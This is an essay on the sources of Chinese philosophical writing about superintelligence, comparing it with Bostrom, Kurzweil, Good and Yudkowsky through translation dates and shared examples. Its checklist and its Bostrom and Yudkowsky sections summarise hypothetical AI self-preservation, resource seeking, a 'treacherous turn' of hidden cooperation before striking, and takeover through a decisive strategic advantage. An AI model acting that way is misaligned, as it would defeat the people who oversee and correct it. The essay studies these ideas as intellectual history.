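# Western sources in Chinese philosophical writing on superintelligence: the evidence of translations, citations, arguments and vocabulary

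## The question, and the Western arguments used for comparison

Superintelligence (超级智能) is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Since about 2015 a number of Chinese philosophers have written about it, and some have concluded that it could displace, rule or destroy humanity. Writers in English had raised the same possibility earlier, most prominently the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) in *Superintelligence*. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and several books, had described the coming of such machines much more hopefully. Both men's books exist in Chinese translation. So when a Chinese philosopher writes that superintelligence may end human rule, how can one tell whether the idea was borrowed?

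The answer affects how much weight a shared conclusion deserves, as well as who gets credit for it. If two groups reach a conclusion separately, a reader has some reason to think it has merit, but if one group took it from the other, there is only one piece of reasoning to assess, however many people repeat it.

Four of the Chinese philosophers come up often. Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for a theory of world order that starts from the classical idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"). Zhai Zhenming (翟振明), of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, has written on virtual reality and the mind since the 1990s. Han Shuifa (韩水法), of Peking University, is a scholar of Kant and Max Weber who turned to the effect of artificial intelligence on humanism. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰), of Fudan University in Shanghai, is a philosopher of technology especially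 interested in memory.

### Three possible histories

The same argument can appear in two places because it spread from one group of writers to another (diffusion), because writers arrived at it without contact (independent origin), or because an older text, film or event led both groups to similar ideas (common source). Diffusion requires exposure, meaning an author's contact with the Western argument, though not necessarily through reading. Someone who has never opened Bostrom's book may know its main claims from a newspaper or a colleague.

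The English-language literature also contains both acknowledged borrowing and resemblances whose origin is unclear. In the early 1950s the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage take control, and he named Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* as a source. Marvin Minsky, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1966 that programs able to improve themselves would set off a rapid evolutionary process. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), had presented much the same idea a year earlier. The resemblance alone does not show whether Minsky took it from Good.

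Science fiction is the obvious candidate for a common source. The British computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, argues that it lies behind the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. He compares Bostrom's disaster scenario to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. Wilks is a hostile critic, and he concedes that Bostrom mentions no science fiction at that point, so his case rests on a resemblance. But if he is even partly right, a Chinese philosopher who had seen the film could reach a view quite close to Bostrom's without having heard of him.

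One essay can draw on several sources. A philosopher might fear machine rule because of films he saw when he was young, take one step of his argument from Bostrom, and draw a political conclusion from a theory he worked out twenty years earlier. There is no single answer to whether that essay "comes from the West". Footnotes can also mislead, because a writer may reach an argument alone, find it later in Bostrom, and then cite him. It makes more sense to trace each argument separately, and sometimes each step.

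### A checklist of Western arguments

1. **Machines surpass and replace people.** Machines become more capable than humans and take over humanity's leading place on Earth, with or without killing anyone.
2. **Intelligence explosion.** Once machines design better machines, which design better ones again, their ability grows rapidly.
3. **Accelerating returns and the singularity (奇点).** Kurzweil holds that technical progress speeds up exponentially. The singularity is the predicted point after which machine-driven change outruns human understanding or control.
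4. **Orthogonality thesis.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be a kind or wise one.
5. **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.
6. **Control problem.** How could the makers of a superintelligence keep it from acting against their interests? The problem includes value loading (getting human values into the machine) and the treacherous turn (a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to).
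7. **Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton.** One project gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and the result may be a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

### The older arguments: replacement, explosion, singularity

The fear of replacement is much older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to breed and repair them, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas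 themselves. The two analogies make nearly the same point, a century and a half apart. Anyone who has noticed how people treat animals could arrive at it independently, so this first argument is poor evidence of borrowing.

The idea of an intelligence explosion can be traced more definitely, to Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

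In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" that would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving people. Later writers call the second outcome an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Good thus described both the explosion and an early version of the control problem more than fifty years before Bostrom's book, so an author who has both ideas did not necessarily get either from Bostrom.

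The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion. This is argument mapping, and it lets a reader compare two arguments step by step. Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

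- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument assumes that nothing stops the process, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Setting the argument out in this way shows which line an opponent has to deny. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that no rule-following program could match human thought, denied the first. John Searle objected instead that a machine might reproduce human behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

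Searle's objection is to strong AI (强人工智能), which in philosophy means a machine that really has a mind. Much Chinese writing also uses the term for a machine as able as a human. That is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually 通用人工智能), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Two essays on "strong AI" may therefore be about different kinds of machine.

Kurzweil instead predicts the singularity by extrapolating a trend. He argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its pace rises exponentially. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. If that doubling time stayed constant, the twenty-first century would contain nearly 15,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil puts the figure at about 20,000 because he thinks the doubling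 time is itself shrinking. His extrapolation does not depend on Good's premise that designing machines is the decisive skill, although he cites Good among his predecessors.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computer speed doubles after two years of work, and the faster computers then take over the work. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Machines might become faster in this way without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. A Chinese author who writes "singularity" could mean either process, so the intended meaning is worth checking.

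An author's optimism or pessimism can also help identify sources. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology, and he regards the intelligence that follows as a continuation of human civilization. An author who uses 奇点 ("singularity") for the day machines destroy humanity may have taken the term from Kurzweil but is unlikely to have taken the pessimism from him.

Several objections to the intelligence explosion circulated alongside the argument for it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a largely favourable review of Bostrom's book by the American policy researcher Miles Brundage, collects three. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, found little evidence that putting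 more money into a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in machine learning, suspected that complexity may limit how far intelligence can grow, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. None of these objections refutes the argument, and Brundage thinks settling the dispute requires a better theory of intelligence than anyone had at the time. The objections are also useful for comparison here, because Chinese writers could have borrowed them as well as the argument.

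### Bostrom's arguments about motive and power

Bostrom's most distinctive arguments concern what a superintelligence would want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so intelligence and final goals can vary independently, with small exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal. Bostrom's deliberately silly examples are machines that exist only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

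He notes that the thesis can draw support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Hume could therefore be a common source, since philosophers in Beijing also read him and one of them might arrive at orthogonality from his work independently.

The instrumental convergence thesis then limits how strange the machine's behaviour would be. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists and still has that goal when the time comes, so it has reason to survive and to resist changes to its goals, whatever they are. Brundage's summary adds that it would also have reason to seek greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes his term "basic drives" because it suggests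 an inner urge. Bostrom points out that most people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

Together, the two theses imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice, because it would acquire whatever it needed to pursue a goal to which people are irrelevant. A text in which the machine resents its masters or craves power is therefore closer to films than to Bostrom, who warns in the opening pages of his paper against humanizing machines in this way.

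Wilks objects that Bostrom never explains where values hostile to people would come from, or why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed when humans change theirs as circumstances change. The first objection seems mistaken, because the argument requires only that the superintelligence be indifferent to people. On the second, the 2012 paper argues that an agent that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the goal it has now, and it also lists situations in which an agent would change its goals deliberately. It is fair to ask whether that reason would hold for a mind able to reflect on its own values, and a philosopher could think of this question without reading Wilks or Bostrom.

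The control problem follows from the same theses. If high intelligence does not bring good values with it, somebody has to put them in. Brundage compares the machine with a genie that does what people asked, not what they wished they had asked. He repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, in which a machine told to keep humans safe and happy might shut them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Wilks observes that the novelist Isaac Asimov had already tried to solve this problem with his laws of robotics, so a worry about how to instil rules in a robot could come from fiction. The treacherous turn is more specific. In Bostrom's account, a machine that is still weak has good reason to cooperate, and when it becomes strong enough it strikes without warning. If so, testing, the usual way of gaining confidence in a machine, proves little about how it will behave once it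 is strong.

The last question is how one machine could prevail over everybody. According to Brundage, Bostrom's answer is that a single AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. That lead is a decisive strategic advantage, and a project that used it could form a singleton. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) had introduced this notion years before the book, without tying it to machines. A singleton is a single agency that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of the world under it. A world government with those powers would qualify, so a political philosopher could come to the idea by thinking about world order, long before thinking about computers.

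### Why a shared detail is better evidence than a shared fear

The general ideas on the checklist have many possible sources, while details usually have fewer. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is how often a feature appears in texts by people who had met the Western argument, divided by how often it appears in texts by people who had not. It measures how far the feature should shift one's opinion about whether a text's author had met the argument. Good called likelihoods "weights of evidence" in the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, and held that a rational person should take them into account in every practical inference.

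Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general fear of machine rule appears in 80% of texts by readers of Bostrom and 60% of texts by non-readers. The ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3. If a peculiar illustration appears in 30% of the readers' texts and 1% of the non-readers', the ratio is 30. Multiplying the odds that an author has read Bostrom, as estimated before looking at the text, by the ratio for a feature found in it gives the updated odds.

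| Feature of the text (all figures invented) | Readers | Non-readers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the author is a reader, if 50% before | If 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fear present | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |
| Peculiar illustration present | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% | 88% |
| Peculiar illustration absent | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 41% | 15% |

The general fear barely changes the estimate. It would take about twelve independent resemblances of that strength to equal the one illustration. In the last row, most of these imaginary readers do not use the illustration, so its absence does not rule out that a writer had read the source.

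Real texts offer many details to look for. Bostrom's example of the sand on Boracay would be a very good one. His paperclips are weaker evidence, because the example is famous and people repeat it who know nothing else about him. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives Kurzweil's dates as 2029 for a machine that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil also likes to explain exponential growth with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. The ruler in the story is usually an Indian king, but Kurzweil makes him the emperor of China. A Chinese essay on the singularity that included both the emperor and the chessboard would be hard to explain without Kurzweil's influence.

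The figure for non-readers needs the most care. If a film or a newspaper column has spread the illustration, so that 10% of non-readers use it, the ratio drops from 30 to 3. Details also change in transmission. To explain orthogonality, Brundage, who had certainly read Bostrom, describes an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass. Philosophers know the man who counts blades of grass from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), so someone who found that example in a Chinese text and searched for it only in Bostrom's writings would be misled. Two details from the same page of Bostrom count only once, because anyone who read one probably read the other.

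Even a ratio of 30 establishes only that the author had contact with the Western source. The author may have held the argument for years and picked up the paperclip example last month. A footnote has the same weakness, so its citation function, or what the reference does in the text, matters. It may support a claim, supply a concept, name a view that the author disputes, or merely mention a book. Similarly, a calque, a word formed by translating the parts of a foreign word one by one, shows that somebody once translated the foreign word, but a later author can use the calque without knowing its origin.

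## When and how Western works reached Chinese readers

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to check. Suppose a Chinese essay contains an argument that also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in English on 3 July 2014. If the essay is older than the book, the writer did not get the argument from it, but could have got it from Bostrom's earlier papers on the singleton (2005) or machine motives (2012). If the essay appeared between the English and Chinese editions, the writer read the argument in English, heard of it from somebody else, or worked it out alone. If the essay appeared after the Chinese edition, the writer could have read that instead, but the other explanations remain possible.

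Dates can therefore rule out a source, but they cannot establish that a writer used it. A Chinese edition shows when a work became easy to obtain, not when people first met its ideas. Ruling out a source also takes some care, because essays can wait months at a journal, and one that appears just after a translation may have been written before it.

When using likelihood ratios, a date is part of the starting estimate, made before anyone looks at the text. The date matters a good deal if an essay expresses only a general fear of machine rule, and much less if the essay contains an unusual example.

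### The Chinese editions

The table compares two books with two shorter texts and is not a full list of translations. The shorter texts are a 2006 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, and a 2015 essay by Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why.

| Work | Original | Chinese title | Publisher or channel | Chinese version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | September 2005 | 奇点临近 ("The singularity approaches") | China Machine Press | October 2011 | 6 years |
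| Yudkowsky, paper on AI and global risk | Draft of August 2006 | 人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素 ("AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk") | His institute's website | Probably 2008 or later | Probably 16 months or more |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | 超级智能:路线图、危险性与应对策略 ("Superintelligence: roadmap, dangers and coping strategies") | CITIC Press | 2015 | 6 to 18 months |
| Urban, essay on the AI revolution | January 2015 | 人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲 ("AI reaches the singularity: a trilogy of the strongest arguments") | WeChat | February 2015 | About 1 month |

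The details of both books come from the notes to *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong artificial intelligence' change the world?"), a 2016 article by Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun (彭晓芸), then a doctoral student in Zhai's department. The notes give 1 October 2011 as the publication date of 奇点临近, the Chinese translation of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which Viking had published in the United States six years earlier, in 2005.

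Sources disagree about when the Chinese edition of *The Singularity Is Near* first appeared. The journalist Yin Chuanhong's review in 科技导报 (*Science and Technology Review*), *预言一种“深刻的变化”* ("Predicting a 'profound change'"; 尹, 2015), lists it as a first edition of March 2013, but he may have been using a later reissue. On 6 October 2011, someone announced on the book's page on Douban, a Chinese site where readers discuss books, that the Chinese edition was out, so it cannot have first appeared in 2013. A Nanjing bookseller's listing on AbeBooks also gives October 2011.

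Kurzweil's work may have reached Chinese readers even earlier. Yin quotes Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in Chinese, under the title 灵魂机器的时代, but gives no Chinese publisher or date. The quotations could come from an earlier translation, or Yin could have translated them himself.

Zhai and Peng give only the year 2015 for CITIC's Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, so it appeared between about six and nearly eighteen months after the English original. This uncertainty matters mainly for essays from 2015. A Taiwanese bookseller lists a separate edition in traditional characters under a different title, 超智慧:AI風險的最佳解答 ("Superintelligence: the best answer to AI risk").

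The falling delays in the last column may partly reflect how the works were published. A blog essay takes less time to translate than Kurzweil's 672 pages, and WeChat users do not need a publisher. The years between 2011 and 2015 are perhaps more instructive. Chinese readers could buy Kurzweil's book in translation from October 2011, but Yin's review appeared more than three years after that, and ten years after the original. The Chinese edition's availability therefore does not show that philosophers were reading it straight away.

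### Readers who did not need a translation

Zhai had even less reason to wait for a translation of *Superintelligence*, since he had published his own book on virtual reality, *Get Real*, in English in 1998. Its Chinese version, 有无之间 ("Between being and non-being"), came out in 2007, so readers in China waited nine years for it, longer than they waited for Kurzweil's or Bostrom's book.

In the 2016 article he and Peng nevertheless cite the Chinese edition six times, by location in the Kindle file. These citations show that they had the book when they wrote the article, but not when they first encountered its ideas, since a reader who knew the English edition might well cite the Chinese one for the convenience of a Chinese audience.

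Zhai and Peng also cite, in English, an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking on the *Huffington Post* website, a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, on *Time*'s website, and a *Wired* report about a computer's success at the board game Go. They would therefore have met Hawking's question of whether people could control AI in the long term, and Russell's proposal to turn human morality into something a machine can use, even if CITIC had never published Bostrom. Even after reading Hawking and Russell, they conclude that a truly conscious machine would be a descendant of humanity and that its succession would be no catastrophe.

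So the date of the Chinese edition does not show whether a philosopher like Zhai had read the work. It is better evidence about people who worked mainly in Chinese, and about students and journalists, who might then pass the argument on to a philosopher.

### The Yudkowsky translation

The Chinese translation of Yudkowsky (2006), *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, gives neither a translator nor a translation date, so it can be dated only from indirect evidence. Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006. He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and that Oxford University Press published in 2008. The Chinese heading describes the collection as already published, while the heading of the Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, describes it as forthcoming. Unless somebody updated the Chinese heading later, the translation dates from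 2008 at the earliest. It still gives the page numbers of Yudkowsky's other chapter in the collection as "XXX-YYY", so the translator worked from the manuscript.

The latest possible date is harder to establish. The heading contains Yudkowsky's address at singinst.org and the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The address makes an early date likely, but it doesn't prove that the translation is older than the change of name. The Korean heading has the same address and the same old name, which suggests that both translators copied them from the English, and a translator could have done that at any time. Old names also survive in documents issued under new ones. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, has the new name on the title page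 and "The Singularity Institute" in the abstract.

The date matters because the paper contains most of the checklist. Yudkowsky takes the intelligence explosion from Good and explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations. Because 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

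Yudkowsky applies this to a machine that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. Researchers might spend years approaching the threshold and then have very little time once they had crossed it. He offers the reactor as an illustration, and it does not show that machine intelligence has such a number, let alone that the number would stay above 1 as the easy improvements ran out.

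Yudkowsky separates ability from motive with an example of his own. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but this does not mean the future will be full of cheesecake, because the machine may have no motive to bake. He makes the same objection to arguments that a powerful machine would exterminate humanity and to arguments that it would cure diseases. His argument is close to the orthogonality thesis, and he made it six years before Bostrom's paper on the subject. Yudkowsky also thinks a machine could cause disaster without hating people, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

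Yudkowsky illustrates the control problem with a story about an army project to recognise camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained a neural network on photographs, and it passed their tests on other photographs from the same collection but failed at the Pentagon. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In the same way, a machine trained to produce human smiles might behave well while it was weak and later cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine cooperates while it waits for a chance to stop. But Yudkowsky's machine deceives nobody, because the fault was there from the start and only the circumstances have changed.

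The paper also describes a version of the decisive strategic advantage, in which even a small lead could be enough if it came at the right moment. One AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its rival, develop nanotechnology six hours before it, and then stop the rival's work.

If the translation is as old as its web address suggests, these arguments were available free in Chinese well before CITIC published Bostrom. An essay from before 2015 that resembles *Superintelligence* might therefore draw on Yudkowsky. But a file on a foreign institute's website probably had fewer readers than a popular book, and there is no evidence so far that any of the Chinese philosophers read it. It would also have been awkward for a mainland press to publish, because Yudkowsky uses communism as his example of a well-meant project that failed. The best sign that someone had read it would be a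 borrowed illustration, such as the city-sized cheesecake or the comparison of improving the human brain with enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. The tank story is weaker evidence, because people who work on machine learning often repeat it.

### A viral essay, the newspapers and a game of Go

Urban's essay had a much larger audience. It appeared in January 2015, was translated into Chinese within a month, and spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging service. Its reach provoked a response from William Yang Wang (王威廉), who was then finishing a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. In June 2015 Wang (王, 2015) complained in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") that ordinary readers were asking whether AI had really reached the point where people could only wait to die.

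According to Wang, the essay relies on Kurzweil and ends by comparing the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god who may or may not be kind. He replies that the singularity is not a scientific theory, because it has no exact formulation and no testable measure. He also searched the papers of the main American AI association and found nothing by Kurzweil. He offers worried readers a colleague's joke that the robots will run out of battery in twenty minutes. Much of the rest attacks Kurzweil's character and his vitamin business, which have no bearing on whether machines will surpass people.

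In his column, Wang correctly reports that Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in 2045 and live for ever, but elsewhere in it he accuses Kurzweil of frightening the public with a superintelligence that will destroy humanity. A Chinese reader who knew Kurzweil only from this column could think he predicts disaster. Given their content, Kurzweil's own books are an unlikely source of pessimism about the 奇点, but second-hand accounts of them could be one.

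Famous people also spread the worry. Bostrom's centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that Bill Gates had told the chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*. The institute also quoted Elon Musk's comparison with nuclear research, in which releasing the energy is easy and containing it is hard. In August 2016 the World Economic Forum's Chinese website published Ha (2016), *比尔盖茨:了解人工智能,应该读这两本书* ("Bill Gates: to understand AI, read these two books"). One of the two was *Superintelligence* (超级智能). A philosopher who mentions the book may know it from such a recommendation, and one who uses the nuclear comparison could have taken it from Musk as easily as from Yudkowsky.

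Hawking's warnings circulated in several versions. An ethics site at the University of Science and Technology of China has an English essay, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, that is evidently his, since its author mentions having ALS and opening a centre in Cambridge in 2016. The essay credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with the term "technological singularity". It illustrates the argument from indifference with someone who builds a dam and floods an anthill in the valley, despite having nothing against ants. Readers can follow this version of the argument without knowing Bostrom's work.

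The essay also repeats, word for word, the remark about short-term and long-term control that Zhai and Peng had taken from the *Huffington Post*, so even an exact quotation may not show where a writer found it. The essay ends with the old joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it answers that there is one now. The joke and Urban's closing question are two popular sources for the comparison of superintelligence with a god, though a philosopher might also think of it unaided.

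AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. An online version defeated sixty Chinese and Korean players in January 2017, and that May the program beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, at Wuzhen in eastern China. Go is a Chinese game more than two thousand years old, so Chinese readers could understand the significance of these results without translated works.

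AlphaGo's match with Lee complicates the argument from dates, because it took place roughly two to fourteen months after CITIC published Bostrom (the month of publication is missing). If Chinese philosophers wrote much more about superintelligence from 2016 on, the translation, the match or both could be the reason. Publishers also noticed the match. In May, Yang Yang (2016), in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*, reported that CITIC had just published a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics in London. Shanahan explains how human-level AI could improve itself and soon surpass people, though he disagrees with Kurzweil about dates. By the middle of 2016, Chinese readers could learn about the intelligence explosion from at least two CITIC books, so a reader who knew the idea had not necessarily read Bostrom.

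AlphaGo prompted Chinese authors to write, but they could not have got Bostrom's reasoning from it, because a program that plays Go does not show whether intelligence and goals vary independently. Zhai and Peng already cite news of the program from late January 2016, before the match with Lee, and they treat it as a tool, though one that learns. An essay that moves from a lost game to a general fear of replacement could draw on news coverage of the match alone, but if it also explains why a machine with a harmless goal would still seek resources, that explanation must have come from somewhere else.

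### Lectures, institutes and open letters

Ideas could also spread quickly by word of mouth. On 6 July 2017 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari lectured in Beijing. Two days later the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) held a public discussion on artificial intelligence, and it printed the questions and answers on 19 July (文汇报, 2017). An engineer asked one of the speakers, Yu Hai (于海), about Harari's claim that an inorganic human species would gradually replace the organic one, and said Harari also expected people now alive to see the new species move to Mars.

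Yu agreed with Harari that machines so far had intelligence without consciousness, but objected that the prediction that they would end the human species depended on their being conscious. Harari might not have accepted this, and Bostrom certainly would not have, because his argument requires only that a machine be good at achieving its goals. Yu did not need to have read either man to make the objection. He had a one-sentence summary, at most thirteen days old, and worked out the rest himself. If he had later written an essay on consciousness and machine rule, it would have contained a second-hand Western claim and his own objection to it.

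The other speakers' sources can't be traced in this way. Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science, mentioned that some people wanted to merge humans with machines and turn them into gods. He feared that whoever controlled an implanted memory would control the person, and said the merger might be only a gentle way of wiping humanity out. Kurzweil hopes for the merger that Jiang feared, but Jiang named nobody, and he could have got the idea from Harari or from the films and television that came up the same day. The computer scientist Wei Hui (危辉) mentioned Judgment Day from *The Terminator*, and a member of the audience asked about the uploaded minds in *Black Mirror*. The afternoon's discussion drew on a lecture reported at second hand, a Go program and two works of science fiction, and a listener who came away worried would have had trouble saying which of them was the cause.

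The evidence of direct contact is better for more recent writing. In September 2023 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a webinar for a Chinese audience. His slides, Yampolskiy (2023), *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来* ("Safety, defence and the future in AI"), describe the benefits and harms of superintelligence in both languages and include, in Chinese, Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Dong (2025), *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, he gave the talk he had been giving almost exclusively since he left Google in 2023, on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. The audience therefore heard the oldest argument on the checklist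 directly from him.

Two months later, Yang Qingfeng (2025) published the abstract *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, which discusses "superalignment", the attempt to keep machines cleverer than people in line with human values, and a proposal for a "scientist AI". The English version attributes the proposal to "Joshua", evidently Yoshua Bengio. His first name was probably transliterated into Chinese and then back into English, so the error may be evidence of how the proposal reached Chinese readers. By July 2026 there was also institutional contact. The Fudan report *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), which Yang led (Yang, Chen and colleagues; 杨, 陈, 2026), lists Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester as a scientific adviser, alongside several Chinese philosophers on its expert panel.

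Chinese work also reached Western readers. Jeffrey Ding, a graduate student who worked on China at Bostrom's institute, translated a long essay by Zhao Tingyang for his newsletter under the title *The Bostrom of China?* The translation is not evidence that Zhao had read Bostrom, though its title might lead English readers to assume that Bostrom influenced him. It does mean that people close to Bostrom were reading Zhao, and that anything Zhao wrote afterwards could reflect their interest.

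The arrival of open letters is the easiest to date, because a reply has to name the letter it answers. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI*, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance in June 2023, defended two of them, the call to pause giant AI experiments and the statement on AI risk. It argued that they aimed to keep AI development steady, not to end it.

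Zeng Yi (曾毅), a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave an interview in 2026 about a later letter, which called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he warns that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He doubts that the usual method of training machines on human feedback would still work, and says it would be better to slow down. Since the interview was about the letter, he had certainly encountered the Western debate.

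Yet Zeng also expects a superintelligence to develop consciousness and worries that it might turn out "super-malevolent", neither of which Bostrom's argument requires. His preferred remedy is for the machine to develop moral intuition and empathy on its own, whereas the letter asks people to pause its development. The date and topic establish that he knew the letter, but the source of each of these other ideas would have to be traced separately.

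## Chinese arguments written before Bostrom's book was available in Chinese

Chinese texts written before *Superintelligence* are the natural place to look for arguments that the book did not influence. They may still have been influenced by Kurzweil, science fiction, or Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, who warned in the 1950s and 1960s about machines that learn.

The kind of danger an early text describes also matters. The most distinctive items on the checklist concern machines with goals of their own, and a writer can worry that technology is getting out of control without saying anything about such machines.

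### Fears about technology in general

In October 2002 a journal received a paper by Mao Letang (毛勒堂) and Dong Meizhen (董美珍), two doctoral students at Fudan. They listed "the enslavement of people by machines" (机器对人的奴役) among the problems of modern life, along with ecological crisis, poverty and the nuclear threat. They were describing the effects of industrialisation, though the phrase could be mistaken for a fear of machine rule. They explained the modern condition through Friedrich Nietzsche's "God is dead" and Karl Jaspers's remarks on people who have lost their home, and they thought it a mistake to blame science and technology for the loss of meaning. The Western influence on the paper is clear but unrelated to artificial intelligence.

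A decade later Tong Jin (童谨, 2012), in *论现代技术的危险和人的历史责任* ("On the dangers of modern technology and human historical responsibility"), named two dangers. Technology encourages a will to control nature, which damages the environment, and its instrumental reasoning becomes an ideology that distracts people from questions about how to live. The second danger resembles a criticism the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made in the 1960s. Tong proposed democratic discussion of which technologies suit human beings. It would also be hard to find a resemblance to Bostrom in Tong's argument.

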